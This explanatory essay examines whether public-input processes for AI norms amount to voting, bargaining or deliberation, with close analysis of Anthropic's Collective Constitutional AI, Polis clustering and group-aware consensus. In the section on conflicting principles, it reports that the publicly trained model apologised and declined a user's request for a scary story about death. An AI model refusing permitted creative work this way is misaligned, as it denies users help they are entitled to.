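# Whether participatory processes for setting AI norms are bargaining, voting or deliberation

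## What is the difference between voting, bargaining and deliberation?

In participatory processes for setting AI norms, people outside an AI developer give input on how AI systems should behave. Companies shape that behaviour when they turn a language model (a program that has learned to continue text) into a usable chatbot. They train it further, either on people's judgments of its answers or on a written list of principles, which developers call a constitution. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, point out that both methods leave open whose judgments count and how to combine them when people disagree.

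Since 2023, several organisations have asked members of the public how AI should behave. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, used public votes to draw up a constitution in a project called Collective Constitutional AI. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, funded ten teams to experiment with "democratic inputs to AI" and later consulted the public on its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. Civic groups have held "alignment assemblies". The organisers took these names from democratic politics, but the names don't show what happened to participants' answers after they were submitted.

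Different theories apply to voting, bargaining and deliberation. Social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting, contains impossibility results, most famously Kenneth Arrow's. Bargaining theory is about what people will agree to when each of them can walk away. Theories of deliberation are about when an exchange of reasons makes a decision legitimate. A result proved for one of these procedures may not hold for another, so we need to know what the participants did before we can judge whether Arrow's theorem dooms "democratic AI".

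### One question, handled three ways

Suppose a developer asks three members of the public, a teacher, a nurse and a taxi driver, to decide how its chatbot should respond when a user asks for its own view on abortion law. The chatbot could decline, summarize the main positions without taking sides, or give an opinion and label it as one. The teacher wants machines kept out of politics, and ranks declining first, the summary second and the opinion last. The nurse thinks people ask because they want help, and ranks the summary first, the opinion second and declining last. The driver thinks whoever picks the "main positions" has already taken a side, and that a hidden slant is worse than an open opinion or no answer. The driver therefore ranks the opinion first, declining second and the summary last.

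The three could vote. Each would hand in a ballot, and an aggregation rule would turn the ballots into one output. From here on, "ballot" means anything a participant hands in: an approval, a ranking, a score, an allocation of tokens or a written reason. If each ticks a favourite, the result is a three-way tie, so they would need a different ballot or rule. Much of voting theory is about which ballot and rule to use. The output is binding because everyone accepted the rule before they knew the result. The losers go along with it although nobody has persuaded or compensated them.

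They could negotiate. Suppose each of them now speaks for a large customer of the developer: a school system, a hospital chain, a taxi firm. The school system threatens to cancel its contract unless the chatbot declines. The hospital chain cares a little about abortion law and a lot about whether the chatbot will answer questions on drug doses, so it gives way on abortion in return for support on doses. The parties make offers, threats and promises instead of counting votes, and a deal needs the consent of everyone who can block it. The disagreement point, or threat point, is what each party gets if they reach no agreement, and the deal holds because each prefers it to that outcome. A party that would lose little if the talks collapsed can hold out for more, and John Nash's bargaining solution expresses this relation as a formula.

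Or they could argue. The nurse asks the driver what is wrong with a summary, and he says it can hide a slant. She proposes that the chatbot explain how it chose the positions it lists, which answers most of his complaint. The teacher, who had feared a machine that campaigns, no longer objects to a summary of that kind. They have ended up with an option that was not on the original list, and two of them have changed what they want. The result binds them only as far as the reasons convince them. If the teacher had stayed unconvinced, the others could not have overruled her through discussion alone.

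| Procedure | What participants put in | Rule | Why the output binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voting | Approvals, rankings, scores | A count that everyone knows in advance | All accepted the rule beforehand, or an authority enforces it |
| Bargaining | Offers, threats, promises | Consent of every party able to block | Each party does better than at its disagreement point |
| Deliberation | Reasons | Agreement on the best-supported view | The participants find the reasons convincing |

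### Real processes mix them

The political theorist Jon Elster has worked on this three-way distinction for decades, mostly with examples from two eighteenth-century assemblies, the Philadelphia convention of 1787 and the French Constituent Assembly of 1789–91. According to Elster (2005), in *L'usage stratégique de l'argumentation*, the French version of a 1995 chapter, people who argue make claims to validity, so a listener can ask whether what they say is true or right. People who bargain make threats and promises, which are tested by their credibility, meaning whether the speaker would really carry them out. The strongest threats rest on resources from outside the assembly. Elster's *Forces and Mechanisms in the Constitution-Making Process* lists foreign powers, police, military forces, terrorism, command over crowds and electoral prospects, and adds the ability to hold out longer than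 the other side.

Pure cases of voting, bargaining or deliberation are rare. Unions and employers trade threats of strikes and boycotts, but they also debate the inflation forecast and the firm's finances. Elster remarks that nobody can bargain over facts like those, any more than over tomorrow's weather. Legislators debate bills on their merits, but the government may also threaten to resign if it loses. Self-interested speakers also disguise their motives by appealing to principle, and bargainers present their threats as warnings. At the Constitutional Convention in Philadelphia, Gunning Bedford of Delaware told the large states that if they dissolved the confederation, the small ones would find a foreign ally. He said he was describing a natural consequence and did not mean to intimidate anyone.

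Voting can shade into bargaining when others can see how each person votes. Elster (1986), in *The Market and the Forum*, observes that social choice theory treats the decisive political act as a private one, the individual and secret vote. Secrecy keeps voters from influencing one another's votes. The French assembly voted in the open, normally by standing or sitting, and Elster (2007), in *The night of August 4, 1789*, describes how it voted on giving the king an absolute veto. The standing vote produced a majority in favour. The minority then demanded a roll call, which let radicals circulate the names of their opponents in Paris, and the result reversed. Both were formally votes on the same question, and fear is the most likely explanation for the change.

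Elster also arranges the three procedures in an idealised sequence, which Eriksen (2009) describes and criticises in *Explicating Social Action*. People argue first, bargain if they cannot agree, and vote if bargaining fails. The vote is then the threat point of the bargaining, since everybody knows it will follow if bargaining fails. Eriksen replies that participants who know the sequence will behave differently from the start, because they do not need to convince everyone and can calculate whose support will be enough when the vote comes. He also rejects Elster's treatment of argument as another way to aggregate preferences, because argument tests preferences and may replace them.

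The second complaint matters more here because a theorem about combining fixed preferences does not describe a process that changes them. *What Deliberative Democracy Means* holds that interest-group bargaining and voting in elections are not enough, and that citizens or their representatives owe one another reasons for the laws they live under. This still allows a vote at the end. In *Deliberative Democracy and Discursive Dilemma*, the philosopher Philip Pettit finds wide agreement among deliberative democrats that members should deliberate first and then vote, with less than unanimity needed to decide the outcome.

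Elster and Eriksen agree that observers find it very hard to tell arguing from bargaining, because people conceal their motives. It is therefore better to classify a process by what is on record, namely the question the participants answered and what the organisers did with the answers.

### Majority cycles and Arrow's theorem

Of the three, voting has the most precise theorems. The teacher, the nurse and the driver from the earlier example could each rank all the options instead of ticking them.

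| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | Decline | Summary | Opinion |
| Nurse | Summary | Opinion | Decline |
| Driver | Opinion | Decline | Summary |

If the three people vote on the options two at a time, the majority's preferences form a circle. The teacher and the driver prefer declining to the summary, the teacher and the nurse prefer the summary to an opinion, and the nurse and the driver prefer an opinion to declining. Whichever option the group picks, two of the three people would prefer the same alternative.

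The Marquis de Condorcet published this paradox in 1785. Because of it, whoever sets the agenda has a good deal of power. If the chair first holds a vote between declining and the summary, and then one between the winner and an opinion, the opinion wins. If the chair starts with the summary against an opinion, declining wins. Elster reports that the political scientist William Riker found a cycle at the Philadelphia convention, among three ways of electing the president. It is less clear how often cycles occur, and in *Explaining Social Behavior* Elster thinks the number of actual cases is arguably small.

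Condorcet's example is trouble for one rule. Arrow, then still a graduate student, started from the other end. He wrote down properties that one might expect of any rule for turning individual rankings into a collective ranking, and asked which rules have them all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives five conditions:

- *Unrestricted domain*: the rule must produce a result for every possible combination of individual rankings, ties included. With three people and three options there are 13 possible rankings each, which makes 2,197 combinations.
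- *Social ordering*: the result must always be a ranking of all the options from better to worse. It may contain ties but never a cycle.
- *Weak Pareto*, or unanimity: if everyone strictly prefers one option to another, the collective ranking must put them in that order too.
- *Non-dictatorship*: there must be no person whose strict preferences the collective ranking follows in every case, whatever everyone else wants.
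- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives*: the collective order of two options must depend only on how individuals order those two.

Arrow's theorem is that no rule satisfies all five conditions when a finite number of people choose among more than two options. Many summaries list only unanimity, independence and non-dictatorship, and build the other two into the definition of a rule.

The Borda count violates independence. It gives an option two points for each first place, one for each second and none for a third. On the rankings above, every option scores three. Now suppose the nurse ranks declining above an opinion, with the summary still first. Declining rises to four points and the summary stays at three, so the collective order of those two changes from a tie to a win for declining, even though nobody has changed their view of declining against the summary. Pairwise majority voting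 satisfies independence but fails on social ordering, as the cycle shows.

Most voting theorists respond by weakening the independence requirement. Conitzer and colleagues describe this as the general lesson for rankings, if one wants to avoid dictators, oligarchies and individual vetoes. Plenty of usable rules remain, but they can disagree. In one example from the paper, three rules choose three different winners from the same ballots. Of the 23 voters, four rank the options ABC, four ACB, nine BCA, four CAB and two CBA. The Borda count puts C first. Instant runoff, which eliminates the option with the fewest first places and transfers its votes, puts A first. Ranked pairs, which breaks the majority cycle by ignoring its narrowest victory, puts B first.

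Relaxing social ordering instead, so that strict collective preferences must still be consistent but ties need not be, works badly. Allan Gibbard showed that every rule which then meets Arrow's remaining conditions creates an oligarchy, a group that gets its way when united and each of whose members can block any strict preference that goes against their own. Riker concluded from Arrow's theorem that government by the will of the people is an incoherent idea. Others reply that there was never good reason to demand all five conditions. Arrow himself called them value judgments and, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, recognised that satisfying all of them is sometimes not even desirable.

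### What the theorem takes for granted

Whether to accept those conditions matters only if Arrow's theorem applies to the process. The theorem covers rankings, but not grades, scores or reasons.

It also needs at least three options, since with two a simple majority satisfies every condition. The options must also be rivals, meaning that the group will end up with only one of them. Declining to answer and giving an opinion are rivals because a chatbot cannot do both in the same reply, but it can follow a principle about honesty and a principle about kindness together. When participants choose principles for a list, the rivals are whole lists, and ten candidate principles already make 1,024 of those, too many for anyone to rank. A separate theory, judgment aggregation, covers yes-or-no verdicts on many propositions.

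The domain must be unrestricted, or close to it. Proofs of this kind typically need rankings to vary freely over only some three of the options, so a small restriction does not help much, though a large one can. The best-known restriction is to single-peaked preferences, where the options lie on a line and each person likes an option less the further it is from their favourite. The driver's ranking does not fit this pattern, because he prefers both silence and an opinion to the summary between them. Morreau (2014), in *Notes to Arrow's Theorem*, points out that no other arrangement of the three options on a line would make all three rankings fit.

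Lastly, Arrow's theorem concerns procedures whose output is a collective ranking. Conitzer and colleagues mention a similar theorem for rules that select one option or a set of choice-worthy ones, so an organiser who wants only a winner does not avoid the problem. Arrow's theorem does not apply to a report that describes where the participants disagree, because that is a different sort of output.

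All of this assumes that people vote honestly. If the first vote is between declining and the summary, and the second is between the winner and an opinion, the teacher gets her worst outcome by voting sincerely. She does better by voting for the summary in the first round, even though she prefers declining, because the summary then wins the second round. Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved independently in the 1970s that a voter can sometimes do better by submitting a false ranking under almost any rule that accepts every combination of rankings, picks exactly one winner, and allows at least three options to win. The only exceptions are rules under which one person always gets their favourite among the options that can win.

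### How much the rule may know

Arrow's rules use only ordinal information, meaning rankings that show which option a person prefers. He deliberately left out cardinal information, which also shows how strongly they prefer it. He saw no way to say how strong one person's preference must be to offset someone else's opposite preference, so he thought a rule could not make meaningful use of measurements of strength even if it had them.

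The economist Amartya Sen treated Arrow's restriction to rankings as one assumption among several. He extended Arrow's framework so that a rule could also use people's utilities (numbers for how well off each option leaves them). Then he worked out what follows from different assumptions about measuring those numbers and comparing them between people. On this view, an impossibility theorem is partly a result about the information the rule is allowed to use.

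Scores from zero to ten show the difference. These agree with the rankings above, down to the last place:

| | Decline | Summary | Opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| Nurse | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Driver | 6 | 5 | 10 |
| Total | 16 | 23 | 15 |

Totals always form a ranking, so there is no cycle, and the summary wins comfortably. But adding the scores assumes that ten points from the driver mean the same as ten from the teacher. If the driver had used a scale up to 100 and multiplied all his scores by ten, the totals would be 70, 68 and 105, and the opinion would win, though his feelings would be the same. Adding scores therefore requires measuring one person's strength of feeling against another's, which is called interpersonal comparison. Sen proved in 1970 that cardinal information without any such comparison leaves Arrow's impossibility in place.

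Berdoz and Wattenhofer (2024) formalise this idea in *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?*. Write u_i(s) for the utility of person i in outcome s. The informational basis consists of measurability, which concerns what one can learn from u_i(s) − u_i(s′), the same person in two outcomes, and comparability, which concerns what one can learn from u_i(s) − u_j(s), two people in the same outcome. If a rule respects that basis, meets conditions much like Arrow's and treats all people alike, then under some technical assumptions the measure of social welfare it maximises must be a power mean, ((1/N) Σ u_i(s)^q)^(1/q), or one of its limits. With q = 1 this is the ordinary average. As q falls towards minus infinity, the result comes to depend only on the worst-off person. The informational basis mostly determines which values of q the designer can use, so a developer who collects scores and averages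 them makes a substantive claim about comparing people, even if unintentionally.

### Four questions for any process

The answers to four questions are enough to place a participatory process among these theories:

1. *What does the process elicit?* Rankings bring Arrow's theorem within reach. Scores raise Sen's problem of comparison. If people hand in reasons, one has to find out whether anyone else read them and could reply, since a comment box collects reasons without any deliberation taking place.
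2. *Do the options exclude one another?* Three rival answers to one prompt do. Thirty principles that could all go into the same document mostly do not.
3. *What rule do the organisers apply?* It may be a published formula or a threshold. It may also be a member of staff who reads the responses and writes a summary, and then there is no fixed function from ballots to output for a theorem to describe.
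4. *Whom does the output bind?* Collective decisions, in the sense of Elster (2015), in *Collective decision making*, are binding on all members of the group. A developer that consults the public and stays free to ignore the result has taken advice, however carefully it counted the votes. And if no participant can block the outcome or make the developer worse off by leaving, nobody has bargained.

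## How did Collective Constitutional AI turn votes into a constitution?

Anthropic trains its models partly by a method called Constitutional AI. A model writes two answers to a prompt, a grader model picks the one that better fits a written principle, and training makes the first model more likely to give answers of that kind. In 2023 Anthropic's employees chose the principles. That year the company partnered with the Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that works on public input into AI, to try principles from members of the public instead. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes the whole process, from recruiting participants to testing the finished model.

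### Who took part and what they did

A survey company recruited 1,002 US adults to match the adult population by age, gender, income and geography. The team could not balance the sample by race because the company's tools did not track it. Two screening questions limited the sample to people who had recently read news about generative AI and had also discussed it with friends or family, so the "public" in this study included only people who already followed AI a little. In pilots without this filter, the team received a lot of spam and off-topic statements.

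Participants used a modified version of Polis, an open-source website that shows people short statements one at a time. They could agree, disagree or pass on each, and after 30 votes they could add their own statements for others to vote on. The organisers started the list with 21 "seed" statements, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's existing constitution. Most were mild, such as a request that the AI be as helpful as possible. The organisers included a few to provoke disagreement, such as one that put the common good above individual rights and another that put individual liberty above collective welfare.

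Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Huang and colleagues report an average of 34 votes per person, although 38,252 votes from 1,002 people is about 38 each. Some of the totals may date from before the team removed invalid participants. Either way, the average participant cast only slightly more than the 30 votes needed to unlock the comment box.

Moderators cut the submitted statements to 275, about a quarter of the original number. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023), the blog post announcing the project, explains that the Collective Intelligence Project moderated the statements alone, using criteria set beforehand. It removed duplicates, nonsense, hateful remarks and statements too garbled to understand. Where it could, it rewrote statements instead of deleting them. For example, it expanded "Never sexually harass" into a full sentence saying that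 the AI should never sexually harass users.

They also removed statements as irrelevant or infeasible, which took more judgement. One said that the AI should report illegal activity, which a chatbot could not do whatever its constitution said. Another said that people with a criminal record should not have access to AI. Both are opinions about how AI should behave or who should have it, even if Anthropic could not train them into a model. Huang and colleagues don't break down the 852 removals by reason, so it is unclear how many were duplicates and how many were opinions like these.

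### How Polis finds opinion groups

Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), in *Polis*, set out the method that the software uses. Everything starts from a table of votes, with a row for each participant and a column for each statement. An agreement counts as +1, a disagreement as −1 and a pass as 0. The cell stays blank if the person never voted on the statement. With four people and three statements, and invented votes, it might look like this:

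| | Be respectful | Put the common good first | Put individual liberty first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant 1 | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| Participant 2 | +1 | +1 | |
| Participant 3 | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| Participant 4 | 0 | −1 | +1 |

In the real table at least six cells in seven were blank, because nobody had time to vote on all 275 statements. Polis fills each blank with the average vote on that statement, so Participant 2 gets +0.33 in the last column. It then uses principal components analysis to draw a map of the participants. The first axis is the direction along which they differ most, and the second is the direction at right angles to it that captures the most remaining difference. In the example, the first column hardly separates anyone. Participants who agreed with one of the other two statements tended to disagree with the other, so a single axis captures most of the disagreement, with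 Participants 1 and 2 at one end and 3 and 4 at the other.

Filling in missing votes with averages pulls people who voted on few statements towards the centre of the map. Polis corrects for this by multiplying each person's distance from the centre by √(C/C_p), where C is the number of statements and C_p is the number that person voted on. For someone who voted on 34 of 275 statements, the factor is about 2.8. Polis drops people with fewer than seven votes.

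The last step is k-means clustering, a standard way to divide points on a map into groups. The algorithm picks k centre points, assigns each participant to the nearest one, and moves each centre to the average position of its members. It repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. Polis tries two to five groups and keeps the number that separates people best, which was two in this study.

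Polis's division of participants into two groups does not show that Americans fall into two camps on AI. In *It Takes Three to Converse*, Gelauff (2026) examines 119 Polis conversations and points out that the software cannot choose a single group. It would therefore divide even a public with no real divisions into two. Of the 114 conversations with a recorded number of groups, 85 had two. Polis also builds each new map from the previous one as votes come in, so the result depends partly on earlier maps. When Gelauff recalculated the groups from the final votes alone, the number changed in 42 of 112 conversations. Huang and colleagues did publish their data and calculations, so others can check how much the constitution depends on this grouping.

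### Group-aware consensus

The grouping matters because it enters the score that decided which statements survived. Group-aware consensus, or GAC, is the share of each opinion group that agrees with a statement, multiplied across the groups:

GAC(s) = ∏ P(agree | g, s), taken over all groups g.

Small and colleagues estimate the share of each group that agrees with a statement as (1 + agreements) / (2 + votes), counting only that group's votes. The added 1 and 2 keep a statement with only two or three votes from scoring close to 0 or 1. Passes count as votes, so "unsure" lowers the score as much as "disagree".

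To see what the multiplication does, suppose that 80 of every 100 participants belong to group A and 20 to group B.

| | Agreement in group A | Agreement in group B | Overall agreement | GAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement X | 95% | 40% | 84% | 0.95 × 0.40 = 0.38 |
| Statement Y | 78% | 80% | 78.4% | 0.78 × 0.80 = 0.624 |

A plain count of approvals puts X first, but GAC puts Y well ahead because most of group B does not agree with X. Huang and colleagues chose GAC to protect against the "tyranny of the majority". Each group's agreement rate has the same influence on the product regardless of the group's size, so one person in a small group has more influence than one in a large group.

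GAC does provide protection, but many other formulas would also provide some. *Community by Design* (2025) credits GAC with capturing a crucial goal but calls it "largely ad hoc". Small and colleagues explain the score's purpose but do not derive the multiplication from any principle, though Nash's bargaining solution also uses it. A developer could just as well rank statements by their agreement rate in the least favourable group. The two methods often give the same order, but they can differ. A statement with 100% agreement in one group and 72% in the other has a GAC of 0.72, so it ranks above one with 80% and 85%, which has a GAC of 0.68. Ranking by the less favourable group would reverse that order.

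Across the 275 statements, GAC ranged from 0.04 to 0.96, with a mean of 0.64 and a median of 0.70. With two groups, a score of 0.70 could mean that 84% of each group agreed. On the median statement, the overall shares agreeing and disagreeing differed by about 75 percentage points. Huang and colleagues conclude that participants tended to agree on how chatbots should behave.

Some of this agreement comes from the platform. Across Gelauff's collection, 82% of statements with at least ten votes drew more agreement than disagreement. Polis also shows popular statements to more people. If one statement has ten agreements and another has ten disagreements, the standard formula makes the first 121 times as likely to come up next, other things being equal. People also rarely object to a request that an AI be respectful. The votes show broad support for general virtues, but only harder questions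 could show whether people agree on what those virtues require.

### From 275 statements to 75 principles

GAC ranks the statements but does not determine how many to keep. The team counted 95 separate ideas in Anthropic's existing constitution, then went down the ranked list of public statements until it had 95 ideas there too. The lowest score included was 0.723. The researchers matched the number of ideas because they thought their training method, which they did not change, was more likely to work on a constitution of familiar length and density. They considered keeping every statement and weighting it by its score. They also considered other thresholds, and said that no "true" reference point existed.

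The 0.723 threshold was demanding, although nobody chose it for its own sake. A statement needed a little over 85% agreement in both groups, or more in one to make up for less in the other. Even if everyone in one group agreed with it, a statement failed if agreement in the other fell below 72.3%. In a hypothetical poll of 1,000 participants, with 800 in group A and 200 in group B, 940 support a statement. If the 60 others all belong to group B, agreement there is 70%, the GAC is 0.70 and the statement fails. If they all belong to group A, the GAC is 0.925 and it passes. Whether a given number of objectors can block a statement therefore depends on how the clustering algorithm grouped them.

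The two seed statements on the common good and individual liberty failed for lack of consensus across the groups. Other proposals, including that AI should have emotion, that it should not give advice and that it should be an ordained minister, failed because few people agreed with them. The finished constitution has no rule on how to weigh individual liberty against collective welfare, perhaps the most political question put to participants. Because the filter leaves out contested subjects, the model's behaviour on them depends on the remaining principles and the rest of its training.

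Next, three people independently identified and merged statements with the same meaning, then settled their differences by consensus. They wanted to avoid giving an idea extra weight just because several participants had submitted it without seeing one another's versions. Anthropic acknowledges that keeping the duplicates would in some sense have preserved majority opinions better, and says the team was unsure it had made the right trade-off. The merging was incomplete, as five of the final principles are about honesty or truthfulness, in slightly different words, and two are about avoiding misinformation.

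Finally, the team reworded the statements as instructions to a grader. "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful." This changes little for a virtue like respect, but it changes more for a prohibition, which becomes a comparison between two answers. The grader still picks one even if both break the original rule. For example, participants had voted on a statement that AI should never control humans. The team merged it with two others into a principle that has the grader choose the response "least likely to control, rule, or lead humans".

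The public constitution had 75 principles, against 58 in Anthropic's version. Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* prints the two lists together and estimates that they share roughly half of their concepts and values. The public list has more on objectivity and on accessibility for disabled people, and its principles more often promote good behaviour than forbid bad behaviour. Some are hard to apply, such as the one calling for the most worthwhile response.

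Huang and colleagues think the seed statements are unlikely to have made a material difference to the output, but comparing the seeds with the final principles gives some reason for doubt. At least nine of the 75 principles use the wording of a seed, alone or merged with other text, and five of those nine seeds came from Anthropic's own constitution. Participants approved these statements and might well have written similar ones unprompted, but part of the overlap between the two constitutions comes from text the organisers supplied.

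*C3AI* (2025), a later study of how to write constitutions for AI, treated the public constitution's 75 principles as the work of researchers who had modified crowdsourced items. It removed that constitution from its dataset and kept the raw statements that drew the most agreement and the most disagreement. This is a sensible choice for studying what participants endorsed, because no participant voted on the merged and reworded principles or on the list as a whole.

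No one voted on what to do when principles conflict, either. Under the constitution, the model should give the most helpful response but also the one least likely to contain uncertain information, and it should be creative but also prefer facts to opinion. Huang and colleagues included each principle independently and left the trade-offs to the model, a choice they list among the study's limitations. The effect shows in one of their test prompts, where a user asked for a very scary story about death. The model trained on Anthropic's constitution wrote one, while the model trained on the public constitution apologised and declined. The researchers connect the refusal with a principle that favours the response that is "least scary". People who agreed that AI should not be scary may have been thinking of threatening machines, and clicking "agree" gave them no way to make an exception for scary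 stories.

### What the trained model showed

The team trained two small models that differed only in their constitutions. They performed about equally well on standard tests of knowledge and language (72.3% for the public version and 72.4% for the other) and of school mathematics (85.6% and 85.2%). On a test for social stereotypes, the public version showed less bias in all nine categories, with a comparatively large difference for disability. Anthropic describes the overall effect on bias as clear but small.

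Human raters found the two models about equally helpful. The models' harm scores differed by 22 points on a chess-style rating scale, a difference that was only just statistically significant. The scale is labelled harmlessness in the paper's text but harmfulness in its table, so it is hard to tell which model did better.

These comparisons show that changing the constitution changed the model, but not that the model followed the public constitution, because the team had no direct measure of adherence and didn't claim to have one. Anthropic says it was likely a mistake to train both models on the same prompts, some of which may not have involved the public's principles. The team also didn't test a third constitution of similar length from another source, so the lower bias can't be credited to public participation itself. A different group of employees might have written principles with the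 same effect.

### Approvals of separate statements

Participants in the study voted to approve or disapprove of individual statements, but were not asked which of two statements they preferred. If a participant agreed with both "AI should be respectful" and "AI should not lie", their votes did not show which should take priority if the two conflicted.

The ballot did not record strength of feeling either, so someone who cared passionately about privacy and someone who mildly favoured it cast the same vote. Small and colleagues discuss letting participants mark a statement as important to them, but only as future work. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they gave all principles the same weight, though some probably matter more to people than others. The process also did not record a threat point or invite offers, so it provides none of the information that bargaining theory needs.

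The role of reasons is less clear-cut, because Anthropic called the exercise "online deliberation". The Collective Intelligence Project's *CIP and Anthropic launch Collective Constitutional AI* linked the exercise to the organisation's Alignment Assemblies and described the constitution as collectively designed. Huang and colleagues are more careful, placing Polis between social choice theory and deliberative theory as a tool that "looks to combine the best of each", since participants write the statements as well as vote on them.

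Unlike an ordinary opinion poll, Polis lets participants write the options. A participant could raise something the organisers had not thought of, and others might read it and change their minds. But nobody could reply to a statement, ask its author for a reason or propose an amendment. The makers of Polis deliberately left out reply threads to keep conversations on topic. Early participants could not see later statements unless they came back, and in the median conversation in Gelauff's collection 89% of participants came only once. Huang and colleagues suggest "enabling deliberation between participants" in future studies. Their account of the method supports the social choice part of their description much better than the deliberative part, though whether Polis counts as deliberation at all is a wider dispute. Grossi (2026), in *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation*,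 includes it among deliberation platforms but notes that it treats contributions as independent pieces of text and aims to elicit information, not to make decisions.

Anthropic reports that until shortly before launch, some of the team wanted to use the website All Our Ideas instead of Polis and had built a prototype. All Our Ideas shows people two statements at a time and asks which they prefer. Small and colleagues concede that it is better than Polis at ranking ideas. If Anthropic had used it, the same thousand people would have compared principles with one another, which is the kind of information that Arrow's theorem is about.

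## Which theorems apply to agree-or-disagree votes on principles?

Arrow's theorem does not apply directly to Collective Constitutional AI. Participants did not rank the statements, the statements were not competing alternatives, and the team wanted a list of principles to keep, not a ranking.

The only competing alternatives were whole constitutions, and 275 statements can be combined into 2^275 of them. Arrow's theorem would have applied if participants could have ranked these constitutions in any order, but nobody asked them to. Their votes on separate statements do not reveal such a ranking, because a person might want a rule about creativity or a rule about sticking to facts, but not both.

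### Ballots with only two classes

One could still read each person's votes as a coarse ranking, in which everything they agreed with ties for first place and everything else ties for last. Maniquet and Mongin (2014) study such rankings in *Approval voting and Arrow's impossibility theorem*. Inada showed in 1964 that majority comparisons based on these rankings never form a cycle. Suppose people compare honesty with kindness. Those who approve of both, or of neither, have no preference between the two, so only people who approve of exactly one affect the result. Honesty therefore beats kindness whenever it has more approvals, and a cycle is impossible because majority comparisons always follow the order of the approval totals.

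When each ballot sorts the options into only two classes, ranking the options by their number of approvals satisfies all of Arrow's other conditions. Maniquet and Mongin prove that this is the only rule that satisfies independence and unanimity, treats all voters alike, and ranks two options equally when every voter does.

This result is about ballots, which may be less detailed than people's preferences. Suppose the teacher, the nurse and the driver, whose rankings formed a majority cycle, each ticked their top two options. Each option would get two approvals, so all three would tie. Whichever option the group picked, two of the three people would still prefer some other option to it, but the ballots would not show this.

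A constitution also has only two classes, since each statement is either in or out. Maniquet and Mongin prove that if the collective result may have no more than two classes, every rule that satisfies unanimity and Arrow's independence condition has a dictator. The theorem does not apply to a constitution made from approvals with a fixed threshold, because that rule does not satisfy Arrow's independence condition.

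Suppose two towns of 100 people each adopt any statement that at least 75% of residents approve. In the first town, 60 people approve of both X and Y, 20 approve of X alone and 20 approve of neither, so X is adopted with 80% and Y is rejected with 60%. In the second town, 80 people approve of both and 20 approve of X alone, so both statements are adopted. Each town has 20 people who prefer X to Y and 80 who are indifferent, so Arrow's condition requires the same collective order of X and Y in both. But the threshold rule ranks X above Y in the first town and level with it in the second. This difference seems reasonable because Y has more support in the second town, but Arrow's condition doesn't allow the collective order to depend on that.

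### The case for a fixed threshold

The organisers of a public constitution need to know which statements have enough support to include. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, 2026) studies a general version of this problem, called collective consent. Each voter reports how much they like each option and which options they find acceptable. The rule then returns the set of options to which society consents, which may be all, some or none of them. Somebody else decides later which options from that set to use.

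They consider four conditions:

- *Independence of other candidates*: whether an option passes depends only on which voters approve of that option.
- *Equality*: if every voter values two options identically, both pass or both fail.
- *Anonymity*: the result stays the same if voters swap ballots.
- *Approval monotonicity*: an option that passes still passes if one more voter approves of it.

Dong and colleagues prove that the only rules satisfying all four conditions are fixed thresholds, where an option passes if at least a given share of voters approve of it. In outline, independence makes the result for an option depend only on who approves of it, and anonymity makes it depend only on how many do. Under monotonicity, if 700 approvals are enough, so are 701, which gives a cut-off. Equality makes the cut-off the same for every option. This independence condition differs from Arrow's, which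 concerns how the group ranks a pair of options.

Polis does not ask people how much they like a statement, but Lackner and Maly (2020) had already proved a similar result for approvals alone in *Approval-Based Shortlisting*. They showed that any rule that satisfies an independence condition is a threshold rule.

Neither result determines how high the threshold should be. Dong and colleagues suggest that 40% might be enough in some settings and that 90% might be needed in others. Their theorem also allows a threshold so low that everything passes or so high that nothing can.

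Independence suits their problem because each option must be defensible on its own. It suits a constitution less well because the principles act together on the same model. Two principles that are harmless apart may be redundant or awkward together, and a rule that satisfies independence can't take that into account. Anthropic's team had a sensible reason to merge statements with the same meaning, but doing so broke independence because the treatment of one statement then depended on which others were present.

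### Why group-aware consensus is not a threshold rule

Under group-aware consensus, whether a statement passes can depend on how people voted on other statements. A statement's score is the product of its agreement rates in the opinion groups, and a clustering algorithm forms those groups using the votes on all the statements. The rule is therefore not a simple threshold on the votes for each statement, although a statement had to score at least 0.723 to be included.

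Suppose 1,000 people vote and 140 of them reject statement S. If votes on the other statements split the voters into two groups of 500 by their views on individual liberty, and all 140 objectors land in the same group, S scores 1.00 × 0.72 = 0.72 and fails. Now suppose nobody changes their vote on S, but the other votes split people into two groups of 500 by whether they want a chatty or a formal chatbot. If each group has 70 objectors, S scores 0.86 × 0.86 = 0.74 and passes.

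The cut-off also depends on other statements, because it was the score at which the list reached 95 ideas. If participants had submitted another 20 popular ideas, the cut-off would have risen and some statements would have dropped out even though their votes had not changed.

Fixing the groups, say by region, and announcing the cut-off before the vote would restore independence. But the rule would then violate anonymity, because the result could change if a northerner and a southerner swapped ballots.

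So GAC lacks the justification that the theorem gives fixed thresholds. Whether that counts against it depends on how much one objects to the way fixed thresholds treat minorities. With a threshold of 73%, a group of 27% can never block anything by itself, however strongly its members object and however much they have in common. The number of approvals also can't show whether the objectors are a close-knit minority or people with unrelated complaints. Dong and colleagues make the same criticism of thresholds, and the rule they propose for protecting minorities, an approval version of the proportional veto core, also violates independence. By their theorem, a rule that depends on more than the number of approvals must violate at least one of the four conditions, and the other three are harder to give up.

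Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, describe the Polis score as a "bridging-based ranking", meaning one based on high approval in every cluster of users. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) less accurately calls the collective constitution "a kind of rule by the majority". The chart that Huang and colleagues published shows 708 people in one opinion group and 386 in the other, a total of 1,094, which is somewhat more than the 1,002 participants they report. With groups of that size, and if everybody votes, a statement needs at least 82% support overall to reach a score of 0.723, far more than a bare majority.

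### When principles contradict each other

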